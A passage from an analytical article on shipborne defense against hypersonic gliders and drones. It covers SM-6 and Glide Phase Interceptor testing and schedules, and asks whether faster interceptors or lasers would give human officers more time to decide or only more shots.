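Reach matters most against missiles that arrive from high altitude. If the interceptor can't fly farther than 30 km, the ship gets one shot at the Case D glider outside the 20 km keep-out range. An interceptor of the same speed with enough reach could first meet the glider 126 km away, leaving the ship time for a second intercept attempt at about 30 km. In Case C, the SM-2 can't usefully launch until 90 s before impact, but an interceptor with a higher ceiling could launch earlier.

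### SM-6 and the Glide Phase Interceptor

The American defense against gliders is now the SM-6, in a role called Sea-Based Terminal. A destroyer fires it at a missile that is already coming down on the ship or something nearby. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Missile Defense Agency certifies SM-6 Sea-Based Terminal system upgrade*, the agency's director, Lieutenant General Heath Collins, once called it the "last look, one shot" option. In August 2025 he announced that the third version would protect the fleet.

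He announced this before any SM-6 had hit a glider in a public test. The March 2025 trial used a real target, a medium-range ballistic missile with a hypersonic front end dropped from a transport aircraft, but no real interceptor. A later test, FTM-43, was to use a live interceptor against the same kind of target, according to the Missile Defense Agency. In 2024 Collins told senators that an SM-6 would engage a glide target in fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026. There appears to be no public report of a live intercept.

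SM-6 interceptors have hit ballistic targets:

- In May 2021 a test did not meet all its objectives. In March 2023 a destroyer repeated it and hit a medium-range ballistic missile with a salvo of two, according to the U.S. Pacific Fleet.
- On 28 March 2024 a destroyer hit an advanced target of the same class, the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command reported.
- In the defense of Israel, SM-6s fired in the terminal role showed "high reliability and effectiveness", according to an opening statement by Collins.

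These results show that the SM-6 can hit a very fast target during its final descent. A glider that turns on the way down is harder to hit. DOT&E credits the system with a capability against "select" hypersonic threats, based on both flight tests and computer models.

At a Senate hearing in April 2026, a Pentagon official said the United States has "no defense against hypersonic weapons or cruise missiles today", LEGIS1 reports. The hearing dealt with Golden Dome, so the official may have meant only the American homeland. In that case the statement would not contradict the August 2025 announcement, because destroyers defend only what is near them.

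The Glide Phase Interceptor (GPI), which Northrop Grumman is developing with Japan, should reach gliders before they dive. Collins told Congress that the first deliveries had slipped from 2032 to 2035, and a year later said that new money would bring them forward by four years, according to Defense Daily's *MDA Says GPI To Deliver Four Years Faster After Previous Delays*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Defense Agency Plans Counter-Hypersonic Test in Fiscal 2027* also gives the new date as 2031.

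Even on the faster schedule, delivery is still years away. Airforce Technology's *Northrop Grumman receives $475m contract to accelerate GPI programme* puts the total value at just over $1.3 billion and the preliminary design review, an early check before detailed design, as late as 2028. Delivery three years after that review would be quick for a new kind of interceptor.

In the meantime, the agency plans a test called Project Maverick in fiscal 2027, in which a glide vehicle will fly up the American East Coast. A successful test could lead to an interim weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looks to demo hypersonic weapon interceptor in 2027*.

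GPI would move the first decision earlier. To meet the Case D glider 200 km from the ship, an interceptor averaging 1.7 km/s has to launch when the glider is still 482 km away. If the ship's radar first detects the glider at 500 km, the interceptor has to launch 7 s after detection, before the 8 s of machine time is over. If satellites provide a usable track from 1,000 km, the officer has about 208 s to decide.

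A miss at 200 km also leaves time for a second decision. After a 5 s look, an officer would have about 46 s to approve a slower interceptor for an intercept at 20 km. GPI could therefore give a person more time to decide, but only with the satellites to support it.

### More time for the officer or more shots

Officials mostly present these weapons as a way to save interceptors or add shots. Caudle argued for lasers on the grounds that a launch cell holding a defensive missile can't hold a strike missile. Lockheed Martin's chief executive, Jim Taiclet, said lasers could save interceptors for harder targets, according to UA.News' *US destroyer shoots down four drones with laser*. DOT&E says GPI's purpose is more "depth of fire", meaning more chances to shoot. None of them mentions giving an officer longer to decide. These descriptions are weak evidence of how crews will use the weapons, since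 admirals and companies are usually asking for money when they give them.

In a December 2023 test, a homeland defense interceptor did not fire its third rocket stage, so that it could release its kill vehicle earlier. Collins told senators that this gave crews "increased battlespace" for closer intercepts. If the last possible intercept is closer, the last interceptor can launch later, which could give the release authority more time to decide. But a commander could also use that time to fire another salvo.

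Lasers could help most with slow, ambiguous objects, which gave crews the most trouble in the Red Sea. A drone at 200 km/h takes almost seven minutes to fly from the reference ship's horizon to the assumed laser's 5 km reach. The crew can't fire the laser until then, so it can use that time to identify the object before deciding. The laser's telescope might help by magnifying it. The operator can also switch off the beam in the first second or two, perhaps before it does serious damage. However, the crew has to let a possible attacker come within 5 km.

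For missiles, the incentives favour using the time gained to fire sooner. A captain who does so keeps more chances to intercept and uses fewer interceptors. Both benefits show up in exercise results, whereas giving an officer ten more seconds to decide shows a benefit only when a track turns out to be friendly.

Navies whose ships already record their engagements could compare records from before and after an upgrade to see whether crews use the gain to take longer deciding or to intercept farther out. In Case A, an officer who takes 10 s to decide intercepts the missile about 17 km away with the slower interceptor. With the faster one, the officer could take 20 s and still intercept at 17 km, or take 10 s and intercept at about 19 km, which leaves more time for later shots.

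Several written procedures would also reveal the choice:

- **Firing orders.** An order to engage at the longest possible range spends the gain on shots. An order that names the latest acceptable launch for an unidentified track reserves some of it for the officer.
- **Exercise scores.** If instructors grade crews on seconds from track to launch, crews will learn to give the time away.
- **Laser modes.** A rule that an officer must approve each target before the beam comes on uses the time a drone takes to approach. Leaving the laser in automatic mode by default does not.
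- **Loading plans.** If the Navy does what Caudle wants and fills the freed cells with strike missiles, the crew has fewer interceptors to cover a late decision. A destroyer that gave up 12 of its 48 self-defense interceptors could cover about 25 subsonic missiles with patient single shots, down from about 34. If the officer used up so much time that only one salvo of four was possible, the ship could cover nine.
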